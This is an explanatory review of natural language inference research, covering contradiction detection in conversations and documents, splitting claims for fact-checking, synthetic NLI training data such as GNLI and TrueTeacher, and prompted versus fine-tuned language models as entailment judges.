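The model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI was less accurate than the one trained on DECODE, by 15.8 points on conversations where crowdworkers wrote the contradictions and 11.5 points on conversations with chatbots. Both models compared single messages, so long inputs cannot explain the gap. Some of the 15.8 points could come from the DECODE model learning artifacts in how crowdworkers wrote contradictions, but those artifacts would help it less with contradictions that chatbots produced.

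Artifacts affected the whole-conversation model. It beat the pairwise model by 3.7 points on the written conversations but trailed it by 14.7 points on those with chatbots. Nie and colleagues then deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, so that the correct answer became "no contradiction". The whole-conversation model got only 34.4% of these examples right, while the pairwise model got 78.4%. The whole-conversation model had apparently learned to recognise the kind of last message that crowdworkers write when they have to contradict themselves.

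The choice of pre-trained model also mattered more on unfamiliar conversations. After training on DECODE, pairwise RoBERTa, Electra and BART all scored between 93% and 95% on the written conversations. On conversations with chatbots, RoBERTa scored 84.7%, Electra 80.8% and BART 79.2%.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise method, which compares single messages, misses pronouns and other references that depend on what the other person said. In one conversation, a speaker hears that the other person was served Brussels sprouts and liver, replies "Oh, disgusting," and later says that the dish sounds delicious. The model receives only that speaker's two messages, and the first does not name the food.

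They also tested the pairwise model, which was 84.7% accurate on the balanced test, on the full chatbot conversations, where only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictions. It found 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were real ones. It flagged about 280 messages correctly and 900 incorrectly. The proportion of false alarms could be higher in ordinary use, because some of the crowdworkers had deliberately led the chatbots to contradict themselves.

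A detector with these errors can still help a chatbot choose its replies. Nie and colleagues had a chatbot generate 40 possible replies and used the detector to choose among them. The share that human judges considered contradictory fell from 31.8% to 25.6%, while the share the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%. The second figure fell further because the selection favoured replies the detector did not flag, including contradictions it could not recognise.

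### Contradictions within documents and answers

Any two sentences in a document can contradict each other. In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) had GPT-4 write sentences that contradict news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles. They then either added each sentence to its document or replaced the original sentence with it. People confirmed that the resulting documents contradicted themselves. The dataset has 449 of these documents and 442 without a contradiction.

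When GPT-4 had to answer only yes or no, its accuracy was 53.8%, little better than guessing, and it recognised just 8% of the contradictory documents. It recognised 39% when the instructions also asked it to quote the conflicting sentences. People found the task hard too. On a sample of 150 documents, they recognised 36% of the contradictory ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the rest.

Later models do better. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, on the same dataset and asked it for a verdict without an explanation. It recognised 69% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the others, giving a balanced accuracy of 77.7%.

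In another test, the kind of contradiction affected GPT-4's results more than the length of the document. Li and colleagues told the model that each document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. The list included the altered sentence in 64% of documents of up to 500 tokens and 68% of those over 1,500. GPT-4 found 88% of contradictions involving numbers but only 50% of those involving emotions, such as a rescue team searching "happily" for a missing boy.

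Contradictions more than four sentences apart were easier to find than closer ones, with success rates of 89% and 63%. Li and colleagues think this is because the types of contradiction differ with distance.

Detection also depends on how the contradiction was introduced. Perplexity's model recognised 91% of the documents with an inserted sentence, but only 32% of those where the new sentence had replaced the original. An inserted sentence usually conflicts directly with one still in the document, like a contradiction in an NLI training pair. After a replacement, the original sentence is gone, and the model has to detect a conflict with the surrounding text.

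*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documents in this dataset average 37.5 sentences. A document of 38 sentences has 703 pairs of sentences. The paper points out that a correct verdict is of little use to a reader if the model cannot show where the contradiction is. In its method, a language model removes the sentences it flags as possibly inconsistent, checks the remaining text, and repeats until it flags nothing more. It then reviews all the flagged sentences. This made the model better at identifying the altered sentences, but not clearly better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction.

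Workplace policies pose the same problem on a larger scale. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a local government's personnel rules, whose 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. It counts two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no action can satisfy both. A leave policy for professors cannot contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because nobody is subject to both. As with SNLI's boats, the label depends on whether the two statements are about the same thing.

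Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in these rules and 50 in a university's. A search program and a language model first narrowed the pairs to several hundred candidates. An NLI model, DeBERTa, then judged the candidates. GPT-5.1 also judged them, with and without the five clauses on either side of each one.

| Model | Input | Government: found (of 100) | Government: false alarms | University: found (of 50) | University: false alarms |
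|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Two clauses | 62 | 41 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | Two clauses | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 | With surrounding clauses | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

Giving GPT-5.1 the surrounding clauses removed most of its false alarms. A rule such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could refer to leave, overtime or purchases, and policies often state an exception in the next clause. An NLI model given only two clauses lacks this information. Sami and colleagues did not give DeBERTa the same context, so the comparison does not show how much it would gain.

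When given a whole policy document and asked for every contradiction in it, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the planted contradictions within single documents, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real. The two-stage method also found five real contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's policies.

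A system can rank the statements and have a person check the top few, instead of flagging every suspicious pair. Schuster and colleagues altered one sentence in the introduction of an English Wikipedia article, then compared every sentence with translated introductions from other languages. SENTLI ranked the altered sentence first in 68% of 824 cases and in the top five in 89%. A version trained only on MultiNLI ranked it first in 35%, compared with 17% for random ranking. SENTLI's advantage may be partly due to its training on other edits from VitaminC, the dataset whose test portion supplied the alterations.

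Language models also contradict themselves in their own writing. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2024) found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT produced. Newer research covers longer texts. For example, *Lost in Stories* (2026) provides 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and a program that collects conflicting passages from the stories.

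Checking a long answer for contradictions requires a clear definition, because a writer can correct a mistake or consider two possibilities without contradicting themselves. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, as a contradiction only if they cannot both be true and the writer never withdraws either one. An answer that identifies an artifact as one type of bronze vessel and ends by naming another would qualify.

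Contradictions in step-by-step reasoning seem especially hard to detect. GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of the faulty examples in Liu and colleagues' test and had a balanced accuracy of 65.2%. But the labels in that dataset also cover incoherent reasoning, so some of the missed examples may not contain strict contradictions.

### Splitting a hypothesis into single claims

Many checkers split a long text into single claims before judging it. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister has announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment is down to 3.8%. The evidence for the two halves may be in different places, and one half may be false. If the sentence stays whole, strong evidence for the stimulus can lead a model to accept the unemployment figure as well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly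 accepted complex statements on partial evidence when the splitting program left them whole.

After the text is split into claims, an aggregation rule combines their scores, usually by taking the mean or the minimum. The minimum fits the definition of entailment, since a text is not entailed if any part of it is unsupported. But as with summaries, one mistakenly low score can then cause a correct text to be rejected. If the rule takes the mean instead, a text with one false claim among many true ones can still score high.

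Which rule works better depends on how accurate the model is on single claims. The minimum rule accepts only 43% of correct eight-claim texts if the model is 90% accurate, but 92% if the model is 99% accurate. This may be why experiments on the SummaC datasets disagree. The minimum lowered balanced accuracy in Laban and colleagues' experiment. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, which used SENTLI with reranking, it raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 points and did better on four of the six datasets.

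Splitting can also introduce errors. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires each claim to be indivisible, checkable and understandable without its context. These requirements can conflict. For example, one of the summaries that Yin and colleagues used says that the Serious Fraud Office began investigating the company Petrofac in 2017 as part of a wider probe into Unaoil, a consultancy. A splitting program might produce "It was part of a wider probe," which nobody can check without knowing what "it" is. Replacing "it" with a full description of the investigation makes the claim clear, but puts back some of the other claims that the program was meant to separate.

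*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the tension between isolating facts and restoring their context. It proposes splitting a claim to find evidence, then scoring that evidence against the full claim. According to *CREDENCE*, a language model asked to repair a bad split can create new compound claims while fixing old ones, and programs that split claims sometimes drop the people or things a claim is about.

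Hu, Long and Wang (2025) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that splitting claims improved performance in some studies and reduced it in others. In *MiniCheck* (2024), a claim typically split into two to four facts, and the checker accepted it only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, while smaller checkers had mixed results. Since splitting also required two to four times as much computation, the paper advises against it unless it clearly improves accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adds that the best way to split a claim depends on which model checks the parts.

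The quality of the evidence helps to explain the disagreement. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses real claims, with evidence that people marked separately for each part. Only 8.3% of the parts were false, compared with 20.3% of the whole claims, as expected if one false part can make a claim false. Splitting claims into parts improved the verdicts when each part had its own evidence and the model judged the parts reliably. When the evidence was less specific or the judgements were unreliable, splitting made no difference or made the verdicts worse.

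Two studies of claims about numbers found opposite effects from splitting. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6%, although some claims were split too finely and others that needed splitting were left whole. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting lowered performance, mainly because some of the sub-questions drew the language model away from the central fact. That system also generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered its different aspects, so splitting added less.

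Even a model that judges single claims perfectly could reach the wrong verdict if splitting a text into claims changes its meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no work that establishes when splitting a claim preserves its truth. For example, a program might split the statement that unemployment fell because of a stimulus into two claims, that unemployment fell and that there was a stimulus. Both can be true even if the stimulus had no effect on unemployment.

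## Training data from 38 kinds of text: the GNLI experiment

If models lose accuracy on new text because their training data is too narrow, broader training data should reduce the drop in accuracy. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested this by having language models write a new training set called General NLI (GNLI). It covers 38 kinds of text, including recipes, song lyrics, legal documents and research abstracts, while MultiNLI's training data covers five.

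The researchers first gave a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, 18 sample texts from eight domains, such as tweets and shopping reviews. The model continued the list with new domains and texts. After looking through about 1,000 results, the researchers settled on 38 distinct domains. For each domain, the model then wrote short premises averaging 21 words and paragraphs averaging 60.

A larger model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. It had learned to do this from MultiNLI through prompt-tuning, which trains only a few extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model with 3 billion parameters did this badly. Many of its hypotheses repeated part of the premise or added a negation, much like those of hurried crowdworkers.

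The resulting dataset has 684,929 examples with nearly balanced labels. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of them by hand, and at least two chose the same label for 490. The automatic label matched the majority label 80.4% of the time, and 89.5% of the time on the 344 examples where all three agreed. Some of the disputed pairs are vague. In one, somebody on a support forum promises to post a video "with the solution once my phone finishes resetting", and the hypothesis is that this person has already solved the problem. The automatic label is neutral. Two researchers also chose neutral, and the third chose entailment.

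Because the generator learned from MultiNLI, GNLI should follow roughly the same labelling rule. The experiment mainly changes the inputs.

### Results on eleven unseen datasets

The main test was a benchmark that Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues introduced in *TRUE* (2022). It combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a text is consistent with its source. The texts are news summaries (five datasets), chatbot replies (three), claims to check against Wikipedia (two) and paraphrases (one). Hosseini and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model T5, with 60 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The table gives the mean ROC AUC in percent.

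| Training data | Training pairs | T5 small | T5 large | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 163,000 | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 658,000 | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 671,000 | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Models trained on GNLI outperformed those trained on MultiNLI on every test dataset at every model size, but the average lead shrank from 8.6 points with the smallest model to 3.0 with the largest. For T5 XXL, training on the three older datasets combined worked as well as training on GNLI.

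The largest models may be running out of room to improve. When Honovich and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen examples, they found that 10 had the wrong label. Suppose that this rate holds in both classes, and that a perfect judge compares a "consistent" example with an "inconsistent" one. Both labels are right 81% of the time, and the judge ranks the pair correctly. In another 18% of cases one label is wrong, so both examples really belong to the same class and the judge's ranking is a coin toss. The judge's ROC AUC would be

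$$0.9^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.90$$

The error rate must vary between datasets, since T5 XXL scores 95% on FEVER. But a mean of 86% is probably closer to the maximum possible score than it looks.

### What produced the improvement?

GNLI differs from MultiNLI in its subjects, premise lengths, number of examples and writer. Hosseini and colleagues ruled out the number of examples by showing that T5 did about as well when trained on a 392,000-example sample of GNLI, about the size of MultiNLI, as on the full set. They did not vary the other three separately. Every GNLI example comes with a domain and a length category, so they could fairly easily have also trained a model on only the short premises, or on only a handful of domains.

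Another of their results suggests that the range of subjects mattered little when the pairs followed MultiNLI's pattern. They also tested the models on the 490 hand-labelled GNLI examples, which come from the same 38 domains as the GNLI training data. Models trained on MultiNLI's five genres scored 75.3%, 82.2% and 83.3% across the three model sizes, and those trained on GNLI scored 77.1%, 83.7% and 82.7%. With 490 examples, differences this small could be due to chance.

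This agrees with the earlier experiments that changed the subject matter but kept the collection method, including those on MultiNLI's unseen genres and on the research papers that Shaik and colleagues used. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites a similar result, in which RoBERTa's F1 fell by only about 2% between subfields of computer science.

The gains on TRUE were also uneven. On the five collections of summaries, GNLI's average lead over MultiNLI was 14.2 points for T5 small, 11.4 for T5 large and 4.4 for T5 XXL. On the other six datasets it was 3.9, 3.1 and 1.7. T5 small trained on MultiNLI scored 37.8% on one set of CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, which means it tended to rank unfaithful summaries above faithful ones. Trained on GNLI, it scored 60.2%. On FEVER, whose Wikipedia text is also outside MultiNLI's genres, GNLI added at most 1.2 points.

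News articles are much longer than the sources in the other six datasets, so GNLI's paragraph-length premises may explain part of this pattern, but they can't easily explain all of it. WANLI imitates MultiNLI's pairs and probably has premises of similar length, yet T5 large scored 16 points higher on that same set of summaries when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI. T5 XXL scored 7 points lower with WANLI than with MultiNLI.

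Liu and colleagues, who created WANLI, had already varied the content of the training data while keeping its size at 393,000 pairs. They replaced part of MultiNLI with another dataset and trained RoBERTa-large on the result. One test was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training data | HANS | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 78.1 | 52.7 |
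| MultiNLI, partly replaced by FEVER | 76.5 | 56.7 |
| MultiNLI, partly replaced by ANLI | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| MultiNLI, partly replaced by WANLI | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| WANLI alone (103,000 pairs) | 89.3 | 81.4 |

FEVER adds Wikipedia text, but it helped far less than WANLI, which starts from difficult examples in MultiNLI. On these tests, difficult pairs seem to help more than unfamiliar subjects. Liu and colleagues could not say which step of their method made WANLI more effective, because testing each variation would have required collecting and labelling another large dataset.

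The generator is harder to assess because Hosseini and colleagues report no hypothesis-only test of GNLI. Since it was trained on MultiNLI, it might reproduce that dataset's annotation artifacts in all 38 domains. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied a similar generator, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. It reproduced and slightly strengthened MultiNLI's association between word overlap and entailment. In its 1.8 million examples, hypotheses made entirely of the premise's words were more than twice as common as in MultiNLI, and about 92% of these pairs were labeled entailment, compared with 90% in MultiNLI.

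Zhang and Pavlick then fine-tuned Llama 2 classifiers on up to 73,080 of the synthetic examples. They expected accuracy to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, but this happened only in some settings. For classifiers with little previous training, enough synthetic data improved accuracy on MultiNLI about as much as the same amount of real data. On HANS, real data usually raised accuracy more or lowered it less. When they selected synthetic examples so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the HANS pairs that break this rule fell towards zero. Ordinary synthetic data didn't cause this drop, but it didn't correct the classifiers' reliance on overlap either.

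### Do larger models close the gap?

Hosseini and colleagues also tested each model on the other datasets' test or development sets. The table gives percent accuracy, with the shortfall in parentheses.

| Trained on | Tested on | T5 small | T5 large | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | ANLI | 31.3 (17.0) | 40.2 (23.4) | 55.4 (17.9) |
| WANLI | ANLI | 36.4 (11.9) | 48.0 (15.6) | 60.0 (13.4) |
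| GNLI | ANLI | 33.0 (15.3) | 45.7 (17.9) | 57.9 (15.5) |
| MultiNLI | WANLI | 56.5 (16.1) | 63.6 (28.5) | 65.9 (20.5) |
| ANLI | WANLI | 52.7 (19.9) | 63.7 (28.4) | 67.0 (19.4) |
| GNLI | WANLI | 56.6 (16.0) | 65.1 (27.0) | 65.4 (21.0) |
| ANLI | MultiNLI | 70.4 (13.0) | 86.9 (4.0) | 90.0 (2.1) |
| WANLI | MultiNLI | 60.4 (23.0) | 81.1 (9.7) | 84.6 (7.5) |
| GNLI | MultiNLI | 82.2 (1.2) | 90.6 (0.2) | 91.8 (0.3) |

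As models get larger, those trained on ANLI or WANLI become nearly as accurate on MultiNLI as those trained on MultiNLI itself. Models trained on MultiNLI also become much more accurate on ANLI, but models trained on ANLI improve by about as much, so the gap hardly changes.

T5 small trained on MultiNLI scores slightly below chance on ANLI, presumably because ANLI's test examples are ones that fooled models trained on MultiNLI. The version trained on ANLI scores 15 points above chance. At XXL size, the two versions score 22 and 40 points above chance. The shortfall stayed steady as the model grew, but MultiNLI training went from providing none of the benefit of ANLI training to more than half of it.

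The WANLI shortfalls are less trustworthy because the WANLI-trained models' scores on WANLI's own test set look too high. After training on WANLI, T5 large scored 92.1%, compared with 86.5% for the much larger T5 XXL and 75.4% for Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large. But the two teams' MultiNLI-trained models scored within about a point of each other on that test set, at 63.6% for T5 large and 64.6% for RoBERTa-large.

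WANLI's labels shouldn't allow a score of 92%. Its pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.60, which corresponds to agreement on about 76% of examples given the dataset's label proportions. When they disagreed, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. Even a model that knew both people's answers would be right on the agreed pairs and on half of the rest:

$$0.76 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.24 = 0.88$$

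Some overlap between the training and test pairs would explain the excess, though Hosseini and colleagues don't discuss it. RoBERTa-large's shortfall of 10.8 points is probably a better estimate of how far MultiNLI training falls short on WANLI. The apparent rise for T5, from 16.1 to 20.5 points, is poor evidence that the gap grows with model size.

Training on GNLI instead of MultiNLI helped little on ANLI or WANLI. At XXL size, the GNLI model scored 2.4 points higher on ANLI and 0.5 points lower on WANLI. Models trained on WANLI did better on ANLI than models trained on GNLI at all three sizes, with less than a sixth as many training examples. Adding more domains under MultiNLI's labelling rule therefore leaves most of the accuracy loss on these two datasets.

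### Examples made for checking summaries

T5 XXL did better on TRUE when trained on data designed for the task than when trained on GNLI. Its mean rose to 88.1% when Hosseini and colleagues trained it on TrueTeacher, a dataset of labelled summaries. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) had built this dataset from real errors made by summarization programs. They trained five T5 models of different sizes to write summaries and ran them on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. FLAN-PaLM 540B judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. It rejected 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest's. Human experts agreed with 89 of the labels in a sample of 100 from the resulting 1.4 million examples.

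Gekhman and colleagues also compared their data with earlier synthetic sets, using 100,000 examples from each. All the examples came from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, so summaries of XSum articles served as the out-of-domain test. These are the ROC AUC scores of an 11-billion-parameter T5:

| Training data | CNN and *Daily Mail* | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI + rule-made examples | 84.2 | 81.3 |
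| ANLI + DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| ANLI + Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI + TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum, which rewrites correct summaries into false ones, raised the score by 6.7 points on the familiar articles and lowered it by 9.6 on the others. Both collections are news, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference. The model had probably adapted to one style of summary. Synthetic data can therefore improve a model on one kind of text and make it worse on another, and an in-domain test would not reveal the decline.

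TrueTeacher was the only set that improved both scores, but it had an advantage because it contained XSum-style summaries. Gekhman and colleagues trained their summarization programs on XSum, although the articles in their data came from elsewhere.

A further experiment tested label quality and the source of the summaries separately. T5 trained on ANLI and Falsesum averaged 80.8% on TRUE's summary datasets. Having FLAN-PaLM relabel the Falsesum summaries raised this to 85.3%. Using TrueTeacher's summaries instead, with enough labels flipped to match Falsesum's error rate, gave 85.5%. Combining TrueTeacher's summaries with the better labels gave 86.4%. Either change alone produced most of the gain, so the source of the examples and the quality of their labels both matter, at least for summaries.

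### Adapting to one target, and varying one thing at a time

A developer who knows where a model will be used can generate data for that setting alone. *Auto-GDA* (Leemann, Petridis and colleagues, 2024) did this for chatbot answers and summaries based on supplied documents. A language model wrote supported and unsupported claims about documents from the target setting, in the style of real, unlabelled outputs. A program then made variations of these claims, used another model to estimate whether each label was right, and kept the most promising examples.

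Across four test sets, a DeBERTa model trained on general data had a mean ROC AUC of 70.8%, 17.7 points below one fine-tuned on human labels from the target (88.5%). The synthetic data raised DeBERTa to 87.8%, which closed all but 0.7 points of the gap. Leemann and colleagues used some human labels to tune the method, but as few as 30 were enough. The training labels did not come from the target's annotators, so a different labelling rule is unlikely to have caused much of the gap.

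Nearly all of the improvement came from the two question-answering sets, where DeBERTa started at 53.0% and 64.5%. It gained less than a point on one of the two summary sets. The question-answering inputs often combine a question with several numbered passages in a fixed layout, so some of the gain may come from learning that layout. Each target also needs its own model.

In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) isolated premise length more directly than Hosseini and colleagues had. They cut the same training documents to about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and had GPT-4o write claims about each version. The number and length of the claims stayed about the same. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B became better at checking claims as the training documents got longer.

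Extra training on long documents did not always raise a model's F1. On financial reports, a subject absent from the synthetic data, Llama scored .55 before extra training. It scored .61 after training on ANLI, .63 after training on synthetic claims about long documents, and .65 after training on both. With only 700 test claims, the differences between the last three scores could be due to chance. Qwen's F1 fell from .66 to between .60 and .62, depending on the kind of synthetic data. Elaraby and Maheswari conclude that synthetic data mainly helps weaker models.

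Synthetic claims can also be too simple. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted how many linked facts a reader must combine to verify a claim. In the synthetic training data for MiniCheck, an earlier fact-checking model, 71% of supported claims needed only one, compared with 43% to 51% in real language-model output, depending on the task. To make harder examples, Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o extract a network of facts from a document and write a claim that links several of them. For a false example, they kept the claim and deleted one link from the document.

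Adding these examples to MiniCheck's training data raised mean balanced accuracy on 11 datasets by 1.3 to 3.1 points, depending on the underlying model. The best version, based on DeBERTa, reached 77.2%, against 75.9% for GPT-4o. Some of the new examples used the same documents as MiniCheck's, so their subjects and sources were unchanged. Leaving out only these 2,068 examples lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points, a small effect that new subject matter cannot explain.

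Lei and colleagues then took claims that need several sentences of evidence and deleted one of those sentences. A model that had combined the evidence should now reject the claim. Of the claims it had accepted with the full evidence, the DeBERTa version of MiniCheck rejected 38%, and even the version with the harder training data rejected only 45%.

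## Large language models as inference judges

GPT-4o came close to Lei and colleagues' best checker without any training on their examples. To use a large language model as an inference judge, developers can either fine-tune it on labelled pairs, as researchers did with BERT, or prompt it. Prompting means describing the task in words, perhaps with a few solved examples, without changing the model's weights.

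Fine-tuning adapts a model to one dataset's texts, label proportions, labelling rule and annotation artifacts. New text may differ in any of these, so all three kinds of mismatch remain possible. Prompting avoids dependence on a single training set but does not settle the labelling rule. For example, an instruction to look for contradictions does not specify whether to treat a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic as the same boat.

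Researchers also cannot measure a drop in accuracy for a prompted model in the usual way, because prompting does not involve training on a particular inference dataset. They can only measure how far the model's accuracy falls below that of a model trained for the test.

### Fine-tuning on 128 examples

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on either MultiNLI or SNLI. Each training run used at most 128 examples and low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model received the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, then "Yes or No?", and its verdict was whichever of the two words it assigned the higher probability.

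The researchers removed neutral pairs because datasets differ in how they label them. This left two labels, so guessing scores 50%. They then tested each model on seven other datasets, three of which are new to this report. SciTail comes from science exam questions, RTE is a general entailment test, and WNLI tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The table gives mean percent accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family, with home scores in italics.

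| Tested on | OPT 30B, MultiNLI | OPT 30B, SNLI | OLMo2 32B, MultiNLI | OLMo2 32B, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | *89.0* | 86.0 | *87.4* | 84.1 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | *96.1* | 81.8 | *98.0* |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 76.8 | 53.7 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 58.8 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 53.0 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 | 69.6 |

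After training on MultiNLI, OPT 30B lost 2.2 points on SNLI but 40.4 on PAWS, where it did no better than guessing. OLMo2 32B beat it by 15 points on ANLI and 18 on PAWS, but trailed it by 21 on SciTail. A researcher who tested both models on only one of these datasets could therefore have ranked either model first, depending on the dataset.

More parameters and more training examples helped mainly on data similar to those examples. Going from the smallest OPT model to the largest raised accuracy on SNLI from 72.7% to 86.8%, but on ANLI only from 50.5% to 53.0%. When the number of MultiNLI examples increased from 32 to 128, OPT 30B's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 89.0% on MultiNLI but fell from 52.9% to 48.6% on PAWS. With so few examples, results also vary a lot between runs. OLMo2 32B's accuracy of 81.8% on SNLI has a reported spread of ±24.8 points.

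The HANS result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning left out neutral pairs, so "No" was the right answer only for contradictions. Many of HANS's non-entailments are neutral, such as pairs that swap a verb's subject and object. A model may get these wrong because it has learned to answer "No" only when two sentences conflict, rather than because it relies on word overlap. ANLI labels neutral pairs separately, which allowed the researchers to remove them. OPT's 36-point drop on ANLI is therefore unlikely to come from differences in how neutral pairs are treated.

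### Does success on one test predict success on another?

A model that improves on data like its training data usually improves on other data too, so scores on any two outside tests look related. To check whether the tests are related beyond this shared improvement, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and used partial correlation to remove the influence of the in-domain score.

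Let $s_t$ be the model's home accuracy at checkpoint $t$, and $s_t^d$ its accuracy on outside dataset $d$ at the same moment. The first step is to fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts the outside score from the home score. The residual is the part that the curve misses:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t)$$

Suppose that the home score at some checkpoint predicts 58% on HANS and 60% on ANLI, and the model actually scores 62% and 57%. Its residuals are +4 and −3. The partial correlation between two outside datasets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals over all checkpoints:

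$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that when the model does better than expected on one test, it also does better than expected on the other. A value near −1 means that it tends to do worse than expected on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent correlation between results on different test sets. The same two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not strengthen with model size, and it made little difference whether the training examples came from MultiNLI or SNLI. So good results on HANS are weak evidence that a model will do well on ANLI or PAWS, even for someone who knows its accuracy on text like its training data.

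Part of the inconsistency may be noise. OPT's accuracy on ANLI and PAWS stayed close to 50%, so its residuals there probably reflect chance more than skill, and there is no reason to expect chance variations in two tests to correlate. OLMo2 32B is a better model for checking this because it scored well above 50% on most of the tests and its scores were steadier during training, but its correlations showed no clear pattern either.

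### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

On familiar benchmarks, fine-tuned models still outperform a prompted mid-sized model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of T5 and DeBERTa beat Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by 11.4 and 10.2 points on MultiNLI. Including solved examples in the prompt helped some models far more than others. One model's F1 rose from 0.51 with no examples to 0.81 with the best selection, while another's rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

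*Lost in Inference* found a similar benefit in 2024 for six Llama and Mistral base models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers presented each pair as a multiple-choice question. Without examples, the models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. They did considerably better with one solved example, and the gains levelled off at about ten. A few examples contain little new information about English or the world, so they probably helped by clarifying the labels and the answer format. GPT-4o's 12-point gain on sentence pairs from scientific papers probably has the same explanation.

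Even with examples, no model exceeded 70% on the third and hardest round of ANLI, though the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, did far better than a fine-tuned BERT. Accuracies on the easier benchmarks reached 80% to 90%. On ANLI, Hosseini and colleagues' T5 XXL scored about 73% after training on all 163,000 of the dataset's pairs, but that score probably comes from different test examples.

Model size mattered a great deal. The researchers also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them during training with four solved examples. The 70-billion-parameter model overtook the fine-tuned BERT on ANLI after about 500 billion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS.

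These scores are history, and current models can do much better without training on a dataset, as *HealMed*'s 2026 results on clinical notes show.

Fine-tuning a model that already does well when prompted can lower its accuracy on other datasets. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often improved results on the training dataset and caused large drops on others. The paper's remedy is to choose the training examples more carefully, which works even when the model's weights are private.

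Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that on MultiNLI, fine-tuning generalised better than prompting with examples. This may be compatible with findings that fine-tuning harms stronger models, because the study covered open models with at most 13 billion parameters, which are less capable when prompted and so have less ability to lose. Elaraby and Maheswari saw the same contrast on financial reports, where extra training helped the weaker Llama model and harmed the stronger Qwen model.

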